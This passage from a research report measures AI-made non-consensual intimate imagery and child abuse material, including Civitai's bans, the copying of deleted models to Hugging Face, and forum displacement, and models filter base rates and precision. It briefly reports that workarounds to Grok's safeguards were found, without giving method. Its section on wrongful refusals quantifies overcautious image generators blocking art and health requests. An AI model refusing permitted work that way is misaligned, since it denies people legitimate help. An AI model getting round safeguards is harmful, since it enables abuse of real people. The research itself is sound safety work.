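The definition of a nudification site matters at least as much. ISD's ten busiest sites had 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports just over 10 million visits in October 2025 to ten of the top sites it tracks, up 4% in six months. Demand is very unlikely to have grown fivefold by the winter. ISD included face-swap tools and general image editors that lacked safeguards, so many visits to its sites may have been unrelated to undressing anyone. Graphika's later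 work is stricter. Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, counts a service only if it clearly offers or advertises sexual images of real people.

A visit may not produce an image either. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* found that some advertised services seem to be scams that never deliver the promised pictures.

App downloads are even weaker evidence. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports a network of more than 400 apps and websites that pose as innocent tools, and cites an earlier group of 38 apps with 483 million downloads. If an app passes for a photo editor, many people must have downloaded it to edit photos.

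Revenue is useful evidence of demand because people seldom pay by accident. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis and Lakatos, 2025) estimates that 85 sites earned up to $36 million a year. ISD found prices from about $0.10 to $1 an image. At those prices, $36 million would buy between 36 million and 360 million images a year, or roughly 100,000 to a million a day. By the *New York Times* count, Grok was posting at least 200,000 sexualised images of women a day at the height of the Grok episode. If the revenue estimate is near the truth, these sites could produce as many images on an ordinary day as Grok did at its peak, with almost none of them publicly visible.

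That calculation is rough. The $36 million is the top of a range, buyers may never use all their credits, and free trials add images that revenue figures don't include. The comparison with Civitai's bounties is safer because the gap is so large. All the recorded bounty payments, for every kind of content, came to about $27,000 in well over a year. Even if nudification sites earned only a tenth of the $36 million, that would be more than a hundred times as much.

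Ease of use helps explain the difference. Gibson and colleagues audited 20 such sites and, according to Cui and colleagues' summary, found that a customer needs only a photograph and a click. Someone who posts a bounty has to wait for a stranger to train an adapter.

### Asking people directly

Surveys aren't limited to particular channels, since a teenager can report being targeted whether the image came from an app, a website or a home computer. But their results vary widely. Thorn's figure for Americans aged 13 to 17 was 6%, while Mantzarlis cites a Save the Children survey in which one in five young people in Spain said that someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude when they were minors.

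Part of the gap may arise because young adults can report on their whole childhood, while a 13-year-old still has several years of it left. False answers could also inflate the figures. If 2% of teenagers who had never been targeted ticked "yes" by mistake or as a joke, Thorn's 6% would correspond to a true figure of about 4%. But some victims never find out they were targeted, which lowers the figures.

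A survey of victims also can't measure how many people make the images. If 60 pupils at a school have been targeted, either three people or 60 could have made the images.

Even so, surveys suggest that official reports capture very little. In October, InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) relayed figures for a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves removed. The service received 397 reports in 2025 of images that children believed were faked or altered, and 420 so far in 2026. If 1% of the UK's roughly four million people aged 13 to 17 had been targeted, that would be 40,000 people, about a hundred times the 2025 count.

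### Child sexual abuse material

Open datasets contain almost no sexual imagery of children because their compilers have to remove it. Possessing or sharing such images is a crime in most countries, and researchers rarely have an exemption. Text prompts may be legal to keep, but publishing them could show others how to make such images. A count near zero in an open dataset therefore reflects this removal.

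The alternative is to rely on organisations that are legally allowed to handle the material, but their totals need careful reading. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports from technology companies and the public. Its count of reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the 2025 figure.

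| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material in training data, reported by others | Over 12,000 |
| Users altering or manipulating existing abuse files, with no prompt in the report | Over 145,000 |
| Users uploading images and adding text prompts to try to generate abuse material | Over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
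| Other uses, such as abusive chats | Over 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | Over 133,000 |

About three quarters of the reports came from companies checking training data, which involves no user request. The four categories that clearly describe users' behaviour add up to about 185,000 reports, or 12%.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces confusion about the number of AI-related reports to a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and a newspaper headline presented the total as a flood of AI-made images. Months later, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Its software had matched files against a database of known abuse images, using a threshold loose enough to produce many false positives.

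Even without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain, six times the 2024 total. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* also reports that its staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000 as such. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children who were direct victims in 2024 and 2025, in many cases of someone they knew.

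The number of reports a company sends to NCMEC can depend more on how it reports than on what its users do. Civitai detected about ninety times as many violating prompts as Invoke did, yet it sent 178 reports and Invoke sent 2,822. Civitai reported only images that a reviewer had confirmed, while Invoke reported every prompt it detected. Civitai showed users 1.26 million warnings, detected 252,511 violating prompts and reported 178 images. Depending on which of these is counted, its rate is about one request in 740, one in 3,700 or one in five million. All of these figures come from the companies, and Thorn didn't audit them.

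The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, counts the material its analysts have assessed. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos for 2025, up 14% on 2024. The number of reports containing such material rose much faster, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The growth rates can differ because one report can contain a single image or hundreds. The 491 reports were about 0.16% of the 311,610 reports of all kinds that IWF's *Annual Report 2025* lists as confirmed.

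Growth seems to have sped up since. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The 2025 figure is below 8,029 because it counts only still images. The rise is steep enough to take seriously, but analysts' counts depend on where and how long they look, and a few large collections could account for much of a half-year's total.

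### Why other researchers can't check much of this

Researchers often can't check a surprising result by repeating the analysis, because the data are gone or nobody may lawfully hold them. Fowler downloads nothing and takes only a few screenshots, which is the right way to treat such files, but it means that nobody else can check the phrase "nearly all". ISD kept no abusive images and didn't test any of the tools. Its researchers reasoned that even a test without a real person's photograph could help to train a model, and that paying for one would fund the operators.

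Leaked data raises problems that a public dataset doesn't. The users never agreed to publication, and neither did the people in the photographs, who may already be victims. European data-protection law gives special protection to information about a person's sex life, and a prompt can reveal such information about its writer and also name its target. Opening an unsecured database may itself be illegal in some countries. A researcher could reduce the harm by reading only the text logs and keeping only counts, but then others would have only the counts to check.

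Using public prompts is easier to defend, though users didn't all agree to the same degree of publicity. *WildChat*'s users agreed to the release of their conversations. People typing in a Discord channel in 2022 knew that others in the channel could read their prompts, but that doesn't mean they agreed to a permanent archive. If a user later deletes a post, researchers should remove it from any shared copy.

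Abusive posts disappear faster than harmless ones, so anyone who rebuilds a dataset a year later from the surviving posts will tend to find a lower rate of abuse than the original study did, even if the original was correct.

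## When a service restricts misuse, does demand fall or move?

The most committed users of a service tend to carry on elsewhere when it bans what they do. Researchers call this movement of users or material to another service displacement. Casual users may well stop, but there is less evidence for that, because most researchers have counted posts and files, and casual users leave few of either.

Each restriction is a natural experiment, since outsiders can compare what happened before and after a change they didn't control. But many of the relevant changes came close together in spring 2025, so their effects are hard to separate.

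| Date in 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 16 March | UK deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content |
| 14–25 April | 4chan went offline after an incident |
| 23 April | Civitai announced tighter content rules |
| 28 April | The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| 5 May | MrDeepFakes closed |
| 19 May | The Act became law |
| 22 May | Civitai announced the removal of all models and images of real people |
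| 23 May | Civitai stopped taking card payments |

### Civitai's two bans

Civitai first banned bounties for content depicting real people between 17 and 22 August 2024. Ghosh and colleagues found that people kept posting them, and both explicit and non-explicit ones were still on the site when the researchers wrote their paper. They don't report how many were posted before and after the ban, although their dataset includes posting dates. A comparison using those dates would omit any bounties that moderators had deleted, because the researchers collected only those still listed.

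The ban may also have raised the share of NSFW bounties, which passed half of the weekly total by September 2024. Most bounties for real people counted as safe for work, so removing all bounties for real people from the dataset would raise the NSFW share from 48% to about 51%, even if demand for sexual content stayed the same.

Payment companies were a major reason for the second ban, which covered the whole site. In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai stopped people earning money from content featuring real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. A month later, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, including those rated PG. Civitai said it had to do this to continue talks with specialist payment partners.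 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company also cited new laws in the US and Europe.

Civitai lost its card processor in the same week, so users could no longer buy the site's currency by card or start new memberships (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). A fall in activity on Civitai after May 2025 would therefore be weak evidence of the ban's own effect.

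The site deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Wagner and Cetinic had counted 33,804 adapters in January. New uploads probably explain most of the difference, because at the December 2024 rate of about 2,400 a month, the total would have reached roughly 44,000 by late May.

No matching count exists for the models that stayed on Civitai. The closest is the 2026 keyword search that found 935 such models across eight hubs, but it would have missed any model whose purpose was disguised.

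### Where the deleted models went

Many of the models deleted from Civitai were copied to Hugging Face under generic names that hid their purpose. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before removal, and users organised on Discord to copy the models. By July 2025 the Discord channel had hundreds of members, some of whom shared software for uploading models in batches. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity wouldn't find the copies, but the users who made them ran a separate website that matched each copy to its original.

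404 Media compared that website with Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models and found over 5,000 copies, so the archivists had saved at least a tenth of the deleted models. If they started with the most popular ones, those models could account for much more than a tenth of past downloads.

The ban also couldn't reach files that people already had. By December 2024, users had downloaded "Celebrity" models almost 15 million times.

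404 Media (2025) reports that many Civitai users and model makers took their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site, after May, but that in July Tensor.Art restricted celebrity and pornographic models too, again because of payment processors. Users can easily get round one site's ban while similar sites stay open, but this is harder when the same companies handle payments for all of them.

Hugging Face didn't reply to 404 Media's questions. Its rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found nothing in them that explicitly banned models of real people. More than a week later the models were still up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. After Transformer sent a list of web addresses, Hugging Face removed some of the models but didn't ban the uploaders. A few accounts seemed to have uploaded much of the collection.

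This is evidence that supply moved. Neither outlet reports how many people downloaded the copies, so we can't tell whether demand moved too. Someone who used to search Civitai for an actress's name would now have to know about the archive, so the copies probably served committed users far better than casual ones.

### Hugging Face a year later

By 2026, people could misuse Hugging Face without downloading an adapter, because the site also hosts Spaces, free demos that run a model in the browser. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for. Every user got an error message and no picture. After a week, the researchers had 1,081 different requests, and a language model classed 73% of them as sexual.

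Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. The researchers couldn't tell how many of those people were real, so 61% isn't quite the rate of likeness abuse. Minors were the target of 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 50 requests in the week.

This data is valuable because it includes requests from people who got nothing back, which is rare. But the error message may have inflated the share by leading people to retry. Someone who tries three wordings of the same request is counted three times, and people who want a nude may be more persistent than people who want a background removed.

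Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as NSFW. That is reasonable for Spaces that do advertise it, but the figure is almost certainly far too high for image editing in general. ChatGPT and Gemini do ordinary edits well and mostly refuse to undress people, so users who are refused have more reason than most to try an open tool. If some of them moved to these Spaces, the 73% is partly a result of displacement, but there is no earlier measurement to compare it with.

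The Spaces had few safeguards. In an audit of popular Spaces, only 3% had code to check the output and none checked the input. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking what, if anything, Hugging Face was doing to protect women and children.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018, and many of the forum's members moved there, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

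When Mr. Deepfakes closed in May 2025, its notice cited data loss and the permanent withdrawal of a "critical service provider". 404 Media could not establish which provider it was or why it had withdrawn (*Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*). The House had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, so the law may have played a part.

Many similar sites existed nine months later. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes a study by Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale, who checked 400 web addresses in February and March 2026. They found 88 sites hosting AI-made non-consensual intimate imagery, 38 of them dedicated to it. Without a similar count from before the closure, we can't tell whether the closure made those sites grow.

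Authorities have since gone after smaller sites. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a New York prosecutor seized the domain names of 12 sites that showed more than 1,200 people. Seizing a domain name takes away a site's address but doesn't necessarily remove its files.

### Three forums before and after

In the most careful study of displacement, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sustained fall in deepfake activity on three forums after the House vote and the closure of MrDeepFakes. They collected posts from 4chan and two sites they call A and B, covering 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025. They treated the vote and the closure as a single event, dated 28 April, which left 23 weeks of data after it.

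A plain comparison of before and after would mix up the event with anything else that affected the forums, such as summer holidays. They therefore used a method called synthetic control. Each forum also had sections for ordinary pornography, which a deepfake law shouldn't affect much. The method combines those sections into a weighted average that follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. If section *j* had *y*ⱼₜ posts in week *t*, the expected number for the deepfake section is

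*ŷ*ₜ = *w*₁*y*₁ₜ + *w*₂*y*₂ₜ + … + *w*ⱼ*y*ⱼₜ

where the weights can't be negative and add up to 1. After the event, the estimated effect is the gap between the real number and *ŷ*ₜ.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if the event had affected it. They then divided each section's average squared gap after the event by its average squared gap before the event. If the deepfake section has the largest ratio among *N* sections, the p-value is 1/*N*.

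| Forum section | Average weekly gap | Gap as a share of the section's average weekly posts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 posts | 32% | 0.100 |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 posts | 47% | 0.037 |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | +111 newly active contributors | | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 posts | 11% | 0.020 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +11 newly active contributors | | 0.018 |
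| Site B, fakes | +17 posts | 8% | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 posts | −13% | 0.167 |

The third column is each gap divided by the section's average over the whole study. The paper treats the 4chan result as significant because 0.100 was the lowest possible p-value with ten sections, but the result is weak evidence by the usual standard.

The absence of a fall is convincing. The paper's stronger claim, that the event *caused* the increases, is much less so.

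The biggest problem is that AI tools were improving quickly in 2025. Better tools would have raised activity in the deepfake sections but barely changed it in the sections for ordinary photographs, and the estimated effect of the event would have included that difference.

Activity on Site A also changed too early to be a response to the closure. It began to diverge in mid-March, and the gap was clear by mid-April. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to the UK's March deadline. When they moved the event date in their analysis to 16 March, the ratio for posts rose from 79 to 635, so the data fit a change in March better than one in late April.

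Site B's increase was in a section for anything made with AI, including pictures of people who don't exist. The two sections most likely to involve real people, "fakes" and "celebrities", showed no significant change. 4chan had come back from an eleven-day outage only three days before the event. Its content more clearly involved real people. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for synthetic sexual images of someone, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals.

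People moving from MrDeepFakes can't easily account for increases this large either. The site had gained about 48,700 posts from 1,880 contributors in its first five or six years, or under 200 posts a week. Site A alone gained 737 a week more than expected, along with some 2,600 extra newly active contributors over the 23 weeks. That count could include the same person twice, because "newly active" means not having posted for two months. Some of these contributors may have been MrDeepFakes visitors who had never uploaded anything, but the study didn't trace individuals between sites. Others may have come from Civitai, whose site-wide ban came in the fourth week after the event.

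### What the laws forbid

The study was also too early to test the full TAKE IT DOWN Act, because it measured how people reacted before anyone had enforced much of the law. The Act makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to comply, eight months after the forum data ended. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on any of the three forums.

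The Act covers publication, so it doesn't prohibit making an image and keeping it. In July 2025, Transformer noted that neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing the tools, though creating such images would soon be illegal in the UK.

On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate imagery and on systems without reasonable safeguards against it. The ban was due to apply from 2 December, subject to formal adoption by the Council of the EU. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, relays the objection that a ban on apps will miss tools hosted on Hugging Face. The safeguards clause might cover some of those tools, depending on whom regulators hold responsible for a free demo that a volunteer has put online.

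In July 2026 the UK was planning its own ban on nudification apps by the end of the year. Its Online Safety Act already requires websites to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, but enforcement is slow. Ofcom, the regulator, opened a case against 4chan in June 2025, and its *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) still listed the case as open in April 2026.

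### Who moves and who stops

Civitai's archivists are the clearest example of committed users. On a site with about 3 million registered users, a few hundred people kept thousands of models available.

4chan lost its request board in May 2026, and some users responded by learning to make the images themselves. Between 20 May and 8 September, over 36,000 posts on the site's technology board mentioned AI image-making, according to Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*. Discussion rose in late June and peaked in early August. Some readers of the guides said they wanted to make sexual images.

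That is about 320 posts a day, many of them about harmless uses. The request board had been getting nearly 2,000 a day early in the year. So most of the old activity did not reappear on the technology board. It either stopped or moved somewhere Open Measures wasn't looking. Cui and colleagues had already found links on the request board to less visible places off the site. Open Measures also started counting too late to have a proper baseline from before the closure.

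When a website closes, people who can run a model at home lose little, but those who relied on others to make their pictures have to find another service. *It Takes a Forum* reports that technically skilled users gathered on 4chan, where they shared adapters. Less skilled users were more active on Reddit, where the researchers found links to 54 commercial nudification apps.

Grok provides the best evidence that casual users stop when a service restricts misuse. After the January 2026 restrictions, people in minimal attire made up a much smaller share of its images on X. But this measure covers only X, and some of those users may have moved to nudification sites.

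Casual users probably stop when finding another tool takes real effort, but in 2026 it often didn't. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites 6,000 Google searches by Genevieve Oh, covering 100 public figures. Over 99% of the searches for a name plus "deepfake" returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page. The people who typed requests into Bouchaud and Semenzin's Spaces needed no technical skill.

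Ordinary visitors have also moved in an earlier case. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on two large sex-advertising sites that closed in 2018, after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, offshore sites had significantly more advertisements and more visitors.

### Measuring displacement properly

The quantity to estimate is

displacement rate = extra activity elsewhere / activity lost at the restricted service

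Suppose a service loses 1,000 abusive requests a week and other services receive 300 more than they would have otherwise. The displacement rate is 30%, and the other 700 requests either stopped or moved somewhere that wasn't measured. A rate above 100% would mean that something else was driving growth at the other services, or that publicity about the ban had attracted new users.

Researchers could now estimate how much of the demand for models deleted from Civitai moved to copies on Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic's list identifies each deleted file by a digital fingerprint, which stays the same when someone renames the file, so researchers could use it to find copies. They could then compare Hugging Face's recent download counts with the past Civitai downloads in Wagner and Cetinic's data. This comparison would not show how much demand moved to private channels.

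Casual users are harder to track, because file counts don't capture them. A service that starts refusing requests could report how many it refuses each week and whether the same accounts keep trying. To see where people go next, researchers would need browsing records shared by volunteers, or traffic estimates for alternative sites. They would need to choose those sites before the restriction, because a list drawn up afterwards will tend to include the sites that grew.

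If the EU ban takes effect in some countries and not others, researchers will have a good opportunity to compare visits to the same sites from inside and outside the EU, before and after the start date. They would have to allow for VPNs, which make a visitor in Paris appear to be in New York, so the ban would seem more effective than it is.

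## What should these rates change in threat models and safeguards?

The public records suggest that designers of safeguards should plan first for ordinary users who upload a photograph of a real woman and plainly ask for a sexual version. A threat model describes who might attack, by what means, against whom and how often, and developers use it to decide which requests to test and which to refuse. Laboratory tests can show what an attacker could do, but measuring how often people try requires records of real use.

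### Skilled attackers and plain requests

Much research on image generators assumes a skilled attacker who searches for odd wordings that get past a filter. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines 191 cases of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024, most of them from news reports. It separates tactics that exploit a system's normal capabilities, such as imitating a voice, from tactics that compromise the system itself, such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions).

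Nearly nine in ten cases involved ordinary capabilities. There were 30 recorded attacks on the systems themselves, and 28 of those were research demonstrations. In one of the remaining two, artists wanted to stop companies from training on their work, and in the other, someone offered users an uncensored chatbot.

These counts don't show how common each kind of misuse is. Marchal and colleagues recorded impersonation 56 times and non-consensual intimate imagery 24 times, but journalists are far more likely to report on a deepfake of a president than one of a classmate. Successful jailbreaks may also never reach the press. The study shows that people can do a lot of harm without technical skill, but it doesn't show that skilled attacks are rare.

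Later incident collections have the same weakness. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents involving all kinds of AI and concluded that academic work often focuses too much on adversarial attacks. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analysed 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people made in those years, so it used the popularity of eight software projects as a stand-in. Prompt datasets avoid this problem because they also include harmless requests.

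The requests to Grok were mostly plain, and the people who make such images can be very young. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) reports that fake sexual images spread through more than 500 South Korean schools in August 2024, and that over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. Giakoumoglou and colleagues use a similar threat model, in which the attacker has a home graphics card and freely available models and needs no special expertise.

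Skilled attackers still matter, because people who are refused have a reason to look for a workaround. On 9 January 2026, CIR analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were already using to make sexual images of children with Grok. Once one person finds a workaround, others can copy it without any skill. Developers should therefore test plain requests first, then what people type after a refusal.

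### Frequency and severity

A threat model can combine how often people try something with how bad the result is:

expected harm = requests × base rate × chance of success × severity

The chance of success is the share of requests in the category that produce what the user wanted, and severity is the average harm from each success. This example uses invented numbers for a service that handles a million requests a month.

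| Category | Base rate | Chance of success | Successes | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful sexual images that break the service's rules | 20% | 50% | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Sexualised edits of real people | 1% | 30% | 3,000 | 100 | 300,000 |
| Sexual images of children | 0.02% | 10% | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |

Requests for lawful sexual images are twenty times as common as requests to sexualise real people, but they cause a third of the harm. The severity scores behind this estimate are moral judgements that people will disagree about, but they often don't need to be exact. There are about 33 lawful images for every sexualised edit, so the edits deserve more concern if each is more than 33 times as harmful as a lawful image.

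A developer deciding where to spend money should ask how much harm the next month of work on a problem would prevent, rather than go by the problem's total harm alone. A cheap fix for a moderate problem can be a better use of money than an expensive attempt to fix a terrible one.

The published rates also belong in different places in the formula. DiffusionDB's rate counts prompts, so it can serve as a base rate. The 3% that Fontana and colleagues measured counts only requests that Grok fulfilled. It already includes the chance of success, so multiplying it by a success rate would count Grok's refusals twice.

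Severity is the hardest term to estimate. Grok published its pictures under the target's own post, where each one probably did more harm than a picture that stayed on someone's laptop. Harm also doesn't simply add up across pictures, since a hundred pictures of one woman may do a different kind of harm from one picture each of a hundred women.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

Developers usually test safeguards on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts or images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) built one of the best known, I2P, by searching the Lexica website with keywords for seven categories, including hate, self-harm and sexual content. I2P has 4,703 prompts, according to *When Safety Collides* (2026).

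Newer benchmarks often give each category similar weight. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) has roughly the same number of prompts in each main category. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested image editors on 11 categories of equal size, using pictures from *UnsafeBench* (2024). Those categories include spam and political content but not the likeness of a real person. A video benchmark has a category for public figures, which wouldn't cover a private person such as a classmate.

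The mix of content in these benchmarks looks quite unlike the requests in public logs. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated 8,015 images from I2P and three other prompt sets, and three people labeled each one. Horror appeared in 21.5% of the images, nudity in 16.0% and violence in 11.0%, and 42.3% had at least one of the three. Nudity therefore appeared in about 38% of the unsafe images. In the *WildChat* logs, nearly nine in ten flags from OpenAI's tool were for sexual content. Part of that gap arises because detectors find sexual content more easily than hate, but the gap is too wide to dismiss on those grounds.

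A balanced benchmark helps find a filter's weak spots but is a poor predictor of its overall performance. Suppose a filter catches 95% of sexual requests and 20% of requests in each of ten other categories. If all 11 categories count equally, its average is 27%. On a site where 85% of forbidden requests are sexual, it would catch 84% of all forbidden requests. Neither average measures whether the filter stops the sexualisation of real people if no category tests for it. Developers should publish results for each category so that others can weight them by observed requests and by severity.

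Most benchmarks can't supply the other terms in the formula either. *InGuard* (2026) points out that they record which risks a prompt carries but not how severe each risk is, and that most contain only risky prompts. A test without harmless prompts can't measure wrongful refusals. The Six-CD benchmark keeps a prompt only if at least four of five attempts produce an unsafe picture, which makes success look much more likely than it is for ordinary users.

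The toxicity of a prompt can also be a poor predictor of whether the image will be unsafe. Chen and colleagues included 500 highly toxic prompts from 4chan, but only 23% of the resulting images were unsafe. A set of 30 prompts built from templates used much milder language on average, yet 76% of the resulting images were unsafe.

Research on detecting deepfakes has a similar mismatch. Raza classified 389 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 and found that 71% concerned videos of public figures. Only one paper concerned intimate images that people make of others they know, and none of 13 widely used benchmarks covered such images. The true imbalance is probably smaller, because the search found few papers from security conferences, where researchers often use other terms for such abuse.

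The gap is understandable because researchers can share fake videos of politicians but can't ethically share intimate images of victims. A benchmark for likeness abuse could use photographs of consenting adults and record only whether a system refused, without keeping any pictures.

### One filter at three base rates

A filter that works well on a benchmark can be wrong most of the time in ordinary use. Suppose it has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests. If *b* is the base rate, then

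precision = 0.95*b* / (0.95*b* + 0.02(1 − *b*))

The table shows what happens to 100,000 requests at three base rates.

| Base rate | Abusive requests | Caught | Missed | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 3% | 3,000 | 2,850 | 150 | 1,940 | 59% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

The top row corresponds to test sets with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items. A general-purpose image service may be closer to the bottom row, where the filter flags 21 harmless requests for every abusive one it catches. For half of its flags to be correct at that base rate, the filter would need to flag fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests.

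Whether a precision of 4.5% is good enough depends on what the service does with a flag. Blocking one picture makes sense if an abusive picture is at least 21 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. A sexualised image of a real person seems to meet that threshold easily, since the person refused usually loses a few minutes, but a mildly rude cartoon doesn't. Suspending an account or calling the police does much more harm to an innocent person, so a service should never do either based on one such flag.

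**Human review** would catch many of the mistakes, but reviewing every flag is impractical. With 10 million requests a day and a base rate of 0.1%, the filter would produce about 209,000 flags a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 218 people working eight hours a day, and they would spend over 95% of their time looking at strangers' harmless and possibly private pictures. Review makes more sense for appeals, decisions about accounts, and a random sample that measures how often the filter is wrong.

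**Warnings** barely inconvenience honest users, who can read the message and carry on, but determined users can carry on too. Civitai displayed 1.26 million warnings in about nine months, but that figure doesn't measure how many people stopped. A service could find out by showing the warning to a random half of flagged users and comparing what the two halves do next. It should run this test only on borderline requests and block clearly abusive ones for everyone.

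A service can use its threat model to improve precision without a better detector. Suppose edits to photos of people make up 10% of requests and contain all the likeness abuse. If the service runs its likeness filter only on those edits, the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, false alarms fall from 1,998 to 198, and precision rises to 32%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the filter probably makes more mistakes on pictures of people than on landscapes.

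Real systems are also less accurate than this imaginary filter. Yang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT image editors harmful instructions, such as requests to make a picture more offensive. Gemini refused 87.1% of them and GPT refused 81.6%. Gemini also refused 14.0% of benign edits and GPT refused 11.5%, though many of those edits involved disturbing pictures. On 200 everyday photographs, Gemini refused 3.6% of benign edits. If Gemini's refusal rates of 87.1% for harmful edits and 3.6% for benign ones held for likeness abuse, its precision would be about 43% at a base rate of 3%, and 2.4% at a base rate of 0.1%.

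### Who gets refused by mistake

Wrongful refusals affect some people more than others. Someone whose work involves the human body may trigger the filter every day, while someone who makes birthday cards will rarely trigger it.

Artists have the best-documented complaint. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three public nudity detectors on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had removed. The detectors flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of them as unsafe. The researchers treated all artistic nudity as safe, which not everyone would accept, but the detectors also flagged between 7.4% and 35.8% of nudes from an online art encyclopedia. The most lenient detector flagged fewer images of every kind rather than recognising art better, and it missed 28% of a collection of pornography.

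These errors probably affect women more than men. Two of the three detectors flagged female nudes more often than male ones (8.3% vs. 5.5%, and 7.7% vs. 4.5%). The nudes were paintings and other artworks, so this is only indirect evidence about holiday photographs. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same tendency to treat pictures of women as sexually suggestive.

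For sex educators, the nearest evidence comes from *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, an audit by Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024). They tested five image generators with 161 prompts on stigmatised subjects, including reproduction, women's health and artistic nudity. The generators censored 24% of the 805 attempts. Two of the most censored prompts about appearance asked only for a person with severe acne and an obese person. The audit doesn't give a refusal rate for sex education, but an educator who needs a diagram of a breast examination has reason to expect that a generator may censor the request.

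Safer systems tend to refuse more harmless requests, but two systems can refuse nearly the same share of harmful prompts and very different shares of harmless ones. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on harmful prompts and on benign prompts chosen because they looked harmful. Systems that were safer in a given category also tended to refuse more benign prompts in it, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For sexual content, however, Google's Imagen 3 refused 100% of the harmful prompts and 68% of the benign ones, while OpenAI's DALL-E 3, used through its API, refused 98.5% and 34%. Both systems are now old, and their refusal rates would be far lower for everyday prompts.

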